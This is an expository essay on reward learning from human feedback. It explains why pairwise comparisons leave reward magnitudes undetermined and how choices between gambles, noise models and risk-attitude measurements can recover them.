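# Asking labelers to choose between gambles to measure how much rewards differ

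## Why comparing sure outcomes leaves reward magnitudes open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements instead of on a goal specified by a programmer. Labelers, who can be people or language models standing in for them, compare two examples of a system's behaviour and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these judgements by giving each example a number, called the reward, and the system then trains to get as much reward as it can.

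Comparing two sure outcomes shows which is better but, without further assumptions, not by how much. A system that has to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster needs that information. Decision theorists worked out a way to get it in the first half of the twentieth century, and health economists have long used their method. They offer people a choice between gambles and infer the size of the differences from the risks people accept.

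### From comparisons to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where a hand-made reward tends to go wrong. Its method has people judge behaviour instead. Three processes ran at once. The system acted in its environment and trained to raise the reward that the current reward model predicted. The software picked pairs of clips from that behaviour, each a second or two long, and sent them to a labeler, who chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model kept adjusting to fit all the comparisons collected so far. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. With between 15 minutes and five hours of labelers' time, the system learned most of the Atari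 games and simulated robot tasks in the study.

Fitting the reward model takes a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the rewards over each clip to get its return, and call the two returns R₁ and R₂. The chance that the labeler picks the first clip is then

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The log-odds of choosing the first clip equal R₁ − R₂ (some versions multiply this difference by a noise parameter, which is 1 here). Equal returns give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

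*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied this recipe to language models. Labelers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the company fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking, and a reward model was trained on these to assign a single number to any prompt and response. Finally, the language model was trained to maximise the expected value of that number, minus a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned version. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, so the team had to choose a zero point, and they set the average reward of the labelers' written answers to 0.

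Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, even though many labelers use graded scales from "much better" to "much worse". Fitting requires only that the reward model rank pairs correctly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

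### The order of outcomes and the gaps between them

Ordinal information gives the order of outcomes, such as that A is better than B and B is better than C. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps, so it can show whether B is almost as good as A or barely better than C. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses temperature to show that a cardinal scale doesn't require a unique zero or unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

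Suppose a medical question can receive one of three responses: a correct, full answer (A), advice to see a doctor (B), or a dangerous error (C). One system always tries to answer, and gives A 95% of the time and C 5%. Another always gives B. Suppose also that two reward functions agree on every comparison between A, B and C.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Expected reward of answering | Expected reward of referring | Better system |
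|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | The one that answers |
| 1, 0.98, 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | The one that refers |

A labeler who prefers A to B and B to C could hold either view. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the views differ on whether B is worth more than 0.95, and comparing any two of the three responses doesn't show which view the labeler holds.

Suppose the labeler is perfectly consistent and the dataset holds as many comparisons of A with B as of B with C. Any reward that puts A above B and B above C predicts the choices, and its predictions improve as the scale is stretched, so the data don't determine the ratio of the gaps. If the distance from A to C is held fixed, the Bradley–Terry fit is best with B exactly halfway, because narrowing one gap worsens the fit more than widening the other by the same amount improves it. The fitted reward is then (1, 0.5, 0), and training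 favours the system that answers, whatever the labeler thinks of dangerous errors. A neural network that has learned from thousands of other prompts will not place B exactly halfway, but where it places B depends on those prompts and the details of training, not on how large the labeler thinks this gap is.

Real labelers are inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they choose each outcome to estimate the distance between rewards. In principle, this can recover reward magnitudes. If labelers choose A over B 55% of the time, the gap between them is 0.2 on the model's scale. If B belongs at 0.95, the gap between B and C is 19 times as wide, and labelers should wrongly pick C about once in 46 comparisons. If B belongs at 0.98, the gap is 49 times as wide, and they should pick C about once in 19,000. Choosing between the two systems therefore depends on counting rare mistakes.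 People also make mistakes unrelated to reward, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. Random answers at that rate would reverse one comparison in 20, more than twice the error rate expected from the reward gap if B belongs at 0.95.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection with two examples. In one, two responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Labelers would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets mostly contain a single comparison for each pair of responses, which doesn't show how often labelers would prefer one to the other. *Uncertainty-Normalized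 Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that even exact frequencies would determine only the difference in reward divided by the noise in labelers' choices. Labelers may well be noisier on some prompts than on others.

### Gambles and expected utility

A gamble, which most of the literature calls a lottery, is an option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. Utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person prefers options with higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

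We can place B on a scale where A has utility 1 and C has utility 0 by offering the labeler a choice between B for sure and a gamble that gives A with chance p and C with chance 1 − p. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. The labeler takes B when p is low and the gamble when p is close to 1. At some value of p in between, she finds them equally good, and B's utility equals that value. The smaller the gap between A and B is relative to the gap between A and C, the higher p has to be before she will give up B for the gamble.

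At p = 0.95 the gamble describes the system that answers, so a single question about that gamble would settle the running example. The indifference probability is more useful than that one answer because it also applies to other systems. A labeler who is indifferent at 0.97 wants the present system to refer, but would want a successor that errs only 1% of the time to answer. The same arithmetic works for outcomes outside the range from C to A. Suppose D is an error that kills the patient, and the labeler is indifferent between C for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D. Then 0 = 0.9 + 0.1 × u(D), so D has a utility of −9.

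Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed measuring desires through choices under uncertainty in 1926. He was writing at a time when economists who followed Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal an order and nothing more. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They asked what a person's preferences must be like for the method to work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their answer as four axioms:

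- *Completeness.* Of any two options, the person ranks one above the other or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If one option is at least as good as another, it remains so after one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

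They also assume that a gamble whose prizes are other gambles is worth the same as a simple gamble with the same chance of each final prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as a fifth condition.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the person ranks all options, including gambles, by expected utility. The medical example illustrates the idea of the proof. Continuity guarantees an indifference probability for B, say 0.97. Suppose a system gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. By independence, the labeler would be equally happy if a gamble with a 97% chance of A and a 3% chance of C replaced B. This leaves a gamble between A and C alone, with a chance of A equal to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.97, or 0.891. One can reduce any system in this way, and the labeler should prefer the one with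 the highest resulting chance of A, which is its expected utility.

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Multiplying the rewards (1, 0.98, 0) by 4 and adding 1 gives (5, 4.92, 1). Referring still has the higher expected value, 4.92 against 4.8 for answering now, and the gap from A to C is still 50 times the gap from A to B. The theorem also doesn't provide a common unit for comparing people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, two labelers with the same indifference probability may still differ in how terrible they find a dangerous error, so averaging their utilities requires a further assumption.

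This kind of number suits reinforcement learning well because the training objective is itself an expected value. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the theorem in theory lets designers reduce preferences to a single function. He doubts that its conditions hold in practice, because preferences drift while people label, shift with the framing of the question, and can be cyclic. Much of this objection applies equally to plain comparisons, since assigning each outcome a single reward already assumes completeness and transitivity. Using gambles also requires assuming continuity and independence, and people violate independence in well-known experiments.

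Continuity looks doubtful in the kind of case that matters here. A labeler might say that no chance of a dangerous error is small enough to justify a full answer. B then has no indifference probability, and the method can't assign it a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to this objection. Many people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

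### When the gaps matter

Often only the order of the rewards matters. A chatbot that drafts sixteen answers and returns the one with the highest reward would return the same answer if the gaps between rewards were larger or smaller. Some training methods also need only the order. *RRHF* (2023) describes one that learns from comparisons between sampled responses, and contrasts it with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for its instruction-following models, which relies on the actual value of the reward.

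The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. A language model samples its responses, so training shifts probability among them rather than selecting one. Some shifts make both a very good answer and a very bad one more likely, as in the medical example.

Reward magnitudes matter when improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models that differ on three prompts. The first model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the second has slightly better style on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favors the second model, two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which response won can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of candidate models. A system that could give its best response to every prompt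 would avoid this problem, because it would never have to give up one improvement to get another. Real systems have limited capacity, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits them further.

Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trades in a real training run, which used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples. It fell overall but ended higher than it began on 27% of them. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, so the run is evidence that training trades some prompts off against others, but not that the trades are bad. The labels contained no rate of exchange between prompts, so whatever rate the training used came from somewhere other than the labelers.

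## What gamble choices determine about a reward function

If two reward functions predict the same choices in every comparison a labeler could make, no number of comparisons will distinguish them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished with various kinds of data, including comparisons of sure outcomes and choices between gambles.

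In this setting, a system takes an action a in a state s at each step and moves to a new state s′, often partly by chance. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far and the action its next message. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each step a number. The return G is the sum of these rewards over a whole course of behaviour, with each step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1, than the reward of the step before.

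A data source is then a function that maps a reward function to all the choices, or all the choice rates, that a labeler with that reward would produce. Reward functions with the same output form a group. A learner with unlimited data can find the right group, but it cannot use the data to tell which member is the labeler's reward function. Skalse and colleagues describe each group by listing the changes to a reward function that do not affect the data.

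*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, so that R′ = cR. *Masking* changes the rewards of some chosen steps at will. It makes no difference to the data if those steps never occur, either because the environment rules them out or because the system can't reach them from any starting state. *Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode, and sets

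R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a chatbot asks a clarifying question, which earns 0, and then gives a correct answer, which earns 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Let Φ be 1 after the question and 0 at the start and the end. The question's reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, the answer's becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0, and the return is still 0.9. Over a full course of behaviour, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀). If Φ has the same value k in every starting state, all returns fall by k. Skalse and colleagues call this case k-initial potential shaping.

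Leftover ambiguity may be harmless. Scaling, shaping and masking unreachable steps don't change which behaviour earns the highest expected return in the environment at hand. If reward functions differ only in these ways, a developer who only wants that behaviour can use any of them. Ambiguity is harmful when the remaining reward functions favour different behaviour, as (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.98, 0) did for the two medical systems.

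### Comparisons of sure outcomes

A labeler who never errs always picks the behaviour with the higher return and reports a tie when the returns are equal. If she compares clips that can start anywhere and have any length, her choices never determine the scale of the rewards or the rewards of impossible steps. Whether they determine more than the order of the single-step rewards depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that, at worst, her choices would be the same under any other rewards that keep the single steps in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero.

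The medical example is such a worst case if each conversation ends after one reply. Raising the reward for advice to see a doctor from 0.5 to 0.98 preserves the order and the zero, so every comparison comes out the same. Skalse and colleagues also describe an environment where comparisons determine the ratio of the rewards exactly. It has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once, and the labeler reports the tie. Any reward function consistent with this tie must also make the second action worth 1 + γ times the first. So sure outcomes can reveal magnitudes if the same rewards appear in different sums, provided the labeler judges a sequence by adding up the rewards of its steps. Gambles instead require the assumption that the labeler judges a gamble by its average reward.

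If the labeler sees only full trajectories from a starting state, k-initial shaping, scaling and masking unreachable steps don't affect the labeler's choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that at least these changes to the reward function have no effect, and in some environments other changes have none either.

Something similar to the two-action example may happen inside a neural network. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained small Bradley–Terry reward models on simulated comparisons of items with 20 attributes each. In one dataset the choice always favoured the better item, so there were no mistakes to learn from. Across the datasets, the fitted distances between items still correlated with the true ones. A smooth network gives similar items similar rewards, so each comparison constrains many others. However, the simulated utilities also came from a small neural network, which made smoothness a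 safe assumption. *ResponseRank* warns that magnitudes learned this way can be weak, noisy and dependent on details of the architecture.

Now let the labeler make mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with β as the noise parameter. Skalse and colleagues call this Boltzmann noise. With unlimited data, comparisons of clips now determine every reward completely, apart from those of impossible steps. To see why, compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If the labeler prefers the step with probability P, then

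R = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P)).

Full courses of behaviour don't include an empty clip, which would have a return of zero, so comparing them determines the differences in return but not a constant added to every return. In both results, the scale of the rewards comes from β, which Skalse and colleagues assume is known. If β is unknown, the comparisons don't determine the scale.

### Choices between gambles

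Suppose instead that the labeler correctly ranks gambles over full courses of behaviour by their expected return. Skalse and colleagues prove that her preferences then determine the reward function up to positive scaling, changes to the reward on unreachable steps, and k-initial potential shaping, in which every initial state has the same potential k.

The proof treats each course of behaviour as an outcome and its return as that outcome's utility. By the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, another return function G′ gives the same preferences as G exactly when G′ = cG + d, with c positive. The next step is to find which changes to single-step rewards change returns in this way. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the returns by c, but it is harder to find the changes that add a constant d to every return.

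Suppose all returns from starting states fall by the same amount k. Take any state s that the system can reach, and fix a path of n steps from a starting state to s. A trajectory that follows this path and then continues from s has a return equal to the path's return plus γⁿ times the continuation's return. Whichever continuation follows, the trajectory's return falls by k and the path's return changes by a fixed amount, so the return of every continuation from s must fall by the same amount, which we can call Φ(s). The reward of a step is the return from before the step minus γ times the return from after it. Substituting the new returns gives R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

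Gamble choices therefore determine the order of the returns and every ratio of the form (G₁ − G₂) / (G₃ − G₄), but not an absolute unit or zero. Because of potential shaping, gambles over full conversations also don't show which message produced the return.

Gamble choices don't determine the unit of reward, which matters when training weighs the reward against something else. Language-model training usually does this by penalizing drift from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of such training, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(b × reward), where b is larger the weaker the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.02. With b = 50, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. If we double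 all the rewards, it ends up 7.4 times as likely. Both sets of rewards fit the same gamble choices, so the developer still has to decide how strong to make the penalty.

The theorem also assumes that labelers compare gambles over everything the system might do. If they only see gambles between responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own scale, and we can stretch the rewards on one prompt without changing the others. The choices might show that B is 97% of the way from C to A on a medical question, but not whether the distance from C to A exceeds the distance between the best and worst limericks. Plain comparisons have the same limitation. *ResponseRank* notes that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code gives no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's. A gamble has to involve both prompts to link them. For instance, one option could give the good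 medical answer and the bad limerick with some probability, and the bad medical answer and the good limerick otherwise.

Choices between gambles over outcomes determine more about a reward function than an expert's behaviour, another common data source. Methods that infer a reward from behaviour recover at best each action's average reward over its chance results. In the medical example, trying to answer has an average reward of 0.95 if A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but also if A is worth 0.9 and C is worth 1.9. The second reward is absurd, because it values a dangerous error above a correct answer, but it does no damage while the error rate stays at 5%. If a new version of the system could choose its own error rate, it would choose a high one. Skalse and colleagues prove that behavioural data of this kind can leave an action's average reward entirely undetermined once the chances of its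 results change. Gamble preferences rule out the absurd reward because they locate A and C separately on the reward scale. A reward learned from them carries over to an environment with different chances, unless the system can now reach steps that it couldn't reach before.

### Inferring magnitudes from labelers' mistakes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler who sometimes errs reveals more about the distances between rewards than one who never does, because the model infers those distances from how often labelers err.

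But we can only turn error rates into distances if we know the curve that connects them. Halpern and colleagues write the general model as P = F(r₁ − r₂), where the increasing function F describes the noise. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. The normal curve is equally reasonable, and it arises if the labeler's impression of each response varies like a measurement error. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 99.9% of the time.

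| | Logistic noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gap between B and C | 6.91 | 3.09 |
| Ratio of the gaps | 6.9 | 5.0 |

The units of the two columns are arbitrary, but the ratios between reward differences should match, and they don't. If C is set to 0 and A to 1, the same data put B at 0.87 assuming logistic noise and at 0.83 assuming normal noise. For a medical system whose answers lead to A 85% of the time and C otherwise, answering has an expected reward of 0.85, so the system should refer patients under the logistic assumption and answer them under the normal one.

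It would be hard to tell from the data which curve is right. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, and B to C at the same rate. They should then prefer A to C 88.1% of the time under logistic noise and 89.1% under normal noise. Separating those two figures by two standard errors would take around 4,000 judgements of A against C, even if we knew the other rates exactly. Real datasets usually have one judgement for each pair, or a few. Halpern and colleagues report that when there are several, many developers keep only the majority vote, which discards the rates that the method depends on.

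The test also assumes that the noise has the same form for every pair. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, stress that if we assume nothing about the noise, choice rates reveal nothing about preferences, not even which option is better. Suppose a labeler's momentary impression favours the first response by 1 on 60% of occasions and the second by 2 on the other 40%. She picks the first more often, although on average she rates the second higher by 0.2. If we assume symmetric noise, the majority choice is the better one. If we also assume noise of the same form for every pair, a higher choice rate means a larger gap. To calculate how much larger, we need to know the curve that relates choice rates to gaps. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a training method for when that curve is unknown, does not try to recover the reward and uses only the signs of the differences.

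There are good reasons to doubt that the noise is the same for every pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model can determine rewards up to a constant only because it fixes the noise in advance, and proves that comparisons no longer determine the reward once the noise may vary between responses. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) suggests why the noise would vary. A comparison can be hard because the responses are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. In both cases the labelers split nearly evenly, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a small gap. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true gap multiplied by the labeler's attention, and proves that comparison data alone can't separate these quantities. For example, halving the attention and doubling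 the gap gives the same choice rates. This is especially worrying for safety, because labelers can easily overlook a subtle but dangerous error.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. A and C have almost the same wording, so labelers often miss the error in C and prefer A only 55% of the time. They also prefer A to B 55% of the time. B openly contradicts C on the point where C is wrong, and labelers prefer B to C 73% of the time. The majority is correct on every pair. But if the data contain each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins, a result that Halpern and colleagues trace to Zermelo. A's average is 55% and B's is 59%, so the fit ranks B above A.

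One can check for this kind of trouble by adding up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If a single reward explains the choices, the sum must be zero, and the same holds for any other cycle. Xing ran such a test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, and found sums too far from zero to be explained by sampling error. In a separate experiment on perception, the rate at which choices responded to real differences varied sixfold between people. Anyone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the same gap was six times as large for some people as for others.

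Passing the test doesn't guarantee meaningful magnitudes either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers datasets in which the winning response comes from one source and the losing response from another, such as a strong model and a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, and the reward for a response is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the first source is to produce it than the second. A response that the strong model gives 20 times as often as the weak one therefore gets a reward of 3.0, whether its advantage is vitally important or only a matter of punctuation. Pukdee and colleagues also show that when no single reward fits the choice rates, training produces a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often, so the fitted gaps depend on which comparisons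 the developer collected.

People's choices between gambles are noisy too, so the theorem for an unerring labeler doesn't strictly apply to them. But gambles need a weaker assumption about the noise. If it is symmetric, the indifference probability is the gamble's stated probability at which the labeler takes it half the time, whatever the shape of the curve on either side. That probability gives the size of the gap, so rare mistakes at the far end of the curve don't affect the estimate. In 1951, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recount, Mosteller and Nogee treated bets that people accepted about half the time as showing indifference, and derived utilities for sums of money from them. Noise can still mislead tests of expected utility itself. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a dataset that supported rival theories when the analysts assumed equal noise in all choices, but gave those theories no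 advantage when the analysts let the noise vary.

### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

People also face gambles outside experiments. An emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient with chest pain for a heart attack before knowing whether the patient is having one. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) asked what an observer can learn about a person's preferences from many such decisions.

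The patient may or may not be having a heart attack, and the doctor may or may not treat, so there are four possible results. Laidlaw and Russell show that the losses assigned to these results affect the decision only through a single number c between 0 and 1. We can take c to be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c to be the loss from missing a heart attack, with no loss from correct decisions. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) × c and not treating has an expected loss of q × (1 − c). Treating is at least as good when q ≥ c, so c is the doctor's threshold for treating. If her threshold is 10%, then c = 0.1, and she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

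This number again gives a ratio of differences. The ratio c / (1 − c) is how much worse the doctor finds treating a healthy patient than leaving that patient alone, divided by how much worse she finds leaving a sick patient alone than treating that patient. She can't choose who is sick, so her decisions don't show how much worse she finds a treated heart attack than no heart attack at all. A questioner who designs the gambles can ask about that difference too.

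The observer finds the threshold by looking for the chance at which decisions switch. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, log(2/δ) / (p_c ε) decisions are enough, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the chances of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 369 decisions give c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on the 1/(p_c ε) rate by more than a constant factor.

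If the doctor always knows whether a patient is having a heart attack, q is always 0 or 1. She treats the sick and sends the healthy home whatever her value of c, so we couldn't infer c even from an infinite record of her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell make the same point about quarantine. Nobody would isolate a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people who care more about public health would disagree with people who care more about free movement over a traveller with some symptoms and no test.

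The sample bound depends on the doctor always treating above the threshold and never below it. Real doctors don't always do this, and Laidlaw and Russell allow for one kind of failure, in which the doctor chooses the best rule from a limited set. For example, she might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose a patient's full record implies a 30% chance of a heart attack, but the chance is only 8% among all patients with the same two readings. A doctor with c = 0.1 sends this patient home, and an observer who used the full record would wrongly conclude that she accepts a 30% risk. An observer who knows which readings she uses can use the 8% instead, and the same sample bound holds as long as raising c never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat.

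If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, he has to infer that as well. Laidlaw and Russell show that he can still recover c under a further technical condition, which limits how closely a rule based on the wrong information can imitate the doctor's decisions. The number of decisions that suffices now grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. They also show that some looser descriptions of the doctor's imperfection don't determine c even with unlimited data, for example knowing only that the doctor's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones.

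All these results assume that the decider minimises expected cost and that the observer knows the true probabilities in each case. Asking labelers about gambles with stated probabilities makes the second assumption easier to meet, but Laidlaw and Russell caution that people may respond differently to risks they read about than to risks they know from experience.

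## Separating risk attitude from the size of a reward

A labeler may turn down a gamble because its better outcome is hardly better than the sure one, or because she dislikes taking chances. Either reason can produce the same indifference probability. If outcomes come in amounts, such as hours or money, we can at least see how cautious her choices are. For other outcomes, we need a second kind of judgement besides choices between gambles.

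### Outcomes that come in amounts

Suppose a coding assistant can save a programmer some hours of work. A labeler is indifferent between saving one hour for sure and a 50% chance of saving three hours, with nothing saved otherwise. Set the utility of no hours to 0 and of three hours to 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so one hour also has a utility of 0.5. If utility rose in proportion to hours, one hour would have a utility of about 0.33.

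The gamble saves 1.5 hours on average, but the labeler finds it exactly as good as saving one hour for certain. Economists call that certain hour the gamble's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent, which here is half an hour. A positive premium means she is risk-averse in the usual sense, and her utility curve flattens as the hours increase.

The labeler's attitude to risk affects what the assistant should do. Suppose the assistant can either make a small fix that is certain to save an hour, or attempt a rewrite that has a 40% chance of saving three hours and otherwise saves nothing. If its reward is the number of hours saved, it will attempt the rewrite, which saves 1.2 hours on average. If its reward is the labeler's utility, it will make the fix, which has a utility of 0.5, compared with an expected utility of 0.4 for the rewrite.

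The premium has two possible explanations. The programmer may have a meeting coming up, so the first hour matters much more than the next two. Or perhaps every hour matters equally and the labeler hates the chance of getting nothing. Dyer and Sarin (1981) illustrate this with oranges in *Relative Risk Aversion*. Someone is indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of eight or none, which gives a premium of one orange. Suppose that going from none to three is as big an improvement to her as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, and so is the gamble. The whole premium comes from her valuing extra oranges less, rather than from her attitude to risk.

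### Relative risk attitude

Dyer and Sarin separate the two explanations by comparing the utility function u, measured from gambles, with a function v that measures strength of preference without gambles. The difference v(w) − v(x) is larger than v(y) − v(z) whenever the person finds the step from x to w larger than the step from z to y. Each function is unique except for its zero and unit, so the two can be rescaled to share the same endpoints. If they then agree, the person is relatively risk-neutral. If u is a concave function of v, so that it flattens as v rises, she is relatively risk-averse. If u is a convex function of v, she is relatively risk-prone.

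For an even gamble, a simple test is to ask the labeler for the amount that divides the range into two improvements she considers equally large, then compare it with her certainty equivalent. If she puts this midpoint at 1.25 hours in the coding example, the declining value of extra hours explains a quarter of an hour of her premium, and risk aversion explains the other quarter. If she puts it at 0.75 hours, she is relatively risk-prone, although she still counts as risk-averse by the usual measure.

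The usual measure of risk aversion for a smooth curve is −u″/u′, which is larger the more sharply the curve bends. Write u as f(v) and differentiate twice, and it splits into two parts:

−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−f″/f′).

The first part reflects how quickly extra units lose their value, and the second reflects the relative risk attitude. The two can cancel. For example, if v is the square root of the number of oranges and f squares it, then u is the number of oranges. This person judges gambles by the average number of oranges they give. She values each extra orange less than the last, but she likes risk just enough to make up for it.

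Written answers have no natural quantity, such as hours or oranges, to plot utility against. In the medical example, if the labeler is indifferent between advice to see a doctor (B) and a gamble with a 0.97 chance of a correct answer (A) and a 0.03 chance of a dangerous error (C), then B has a utility of 0.97 on a scale from C at 0 to A at 1. That number reflects both how much she values B and her attitude to risk, and more gambles between A, B and C can't separate the two. Suppose we also ask her to compare the differences directly, and she judges the step from C to B to be nine times as large as the step from B to A. Then v(B) = 0.9, and since f raises 0.9 to 0.97, she is relatively risk-averse.

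One response doesn't determine the rest of f. Dyer and Sarin cite an argument by David Bell and Howard Raiffa that a rational person's relative risk attitude should be constant. If so, and she isn't relatively risk-neutral,

f(v) = (1 − exp(−kv)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

and k = 2.24 fits this labeler. The curve predicts that a response halfway between C and A in strength of preference will have an indifference probability of about 0.75. A developer could check that with one more gamble and, if it held up, rely on direct judgements for the other responses. Dyer and Sarin propose something similar for a car buyer who can answer gambles about cost but not about appearance: estimate f from cost and carry it over. This relies on their conjecture that a person in a given role has the same relative risk attitude towards everything, which they put forward for testing.

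*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both u and v in 253 farmers facing uncertain prices, in two consecutive years, and concluded that they were distinct. However, a trustworthy v is hard to get. Dyer and Sarin concede that no observed choice can verify what people report about the strength of their preferences. If a labeler gives careless direct ratings, her errors will be counted as part of her risk attitude.

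### The dispute over what the utilities mean

According to Dyer and Sarin, John Harsanyi held that preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes, with no separate role for risk attitude. An even gamble between two outcomes would then be as good as the outcome halfway between them in strength of preference, and u would equal v. Daniel Ellsberg rejected this view in 1954 because comparing the sizes of two improvements involves no risk.

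The dispute began with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which appeared when economists had just learned to do without numerical utility. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe three reactions. Some economists thought the theorem had brought back the older idea of utility as an amount of satisfaction, others thought it had produced a new kind of cardinal utility, and a third group thought the result was still ordinal. William Baumol's 1958 paper on "the cardinal utility which is ordinal" argued that the new index was, in the earlier economists' sense, "just an ordinal measure" (quoted by Econlib).

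Utilities can seem both cardinal and ordinal, as a small calculation shows. Squaring the utilities (1, 0.97, 0) gives (1, 0.94, 0). If we evaluate a gamble by averaging the square roots of the new numbers and squaring the result, we predict the same choices as we would by averaging the old numbers. We have reason to prefer 0.97 to 0.94 only if we decide to evaluate gambles by a plain average. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call such utility "relatively cardinal", meaning that once we have settled on the expected-utility formula, only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

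Reinforcement learning already uses that formula. A developer who wants a system to take the same gambles as the labeler needs 0.97, whatever it means psychologically. The dispute matters if someone interprets the number as a measure of how much better one response is than another, or wants to remove the labeler's caution from it.

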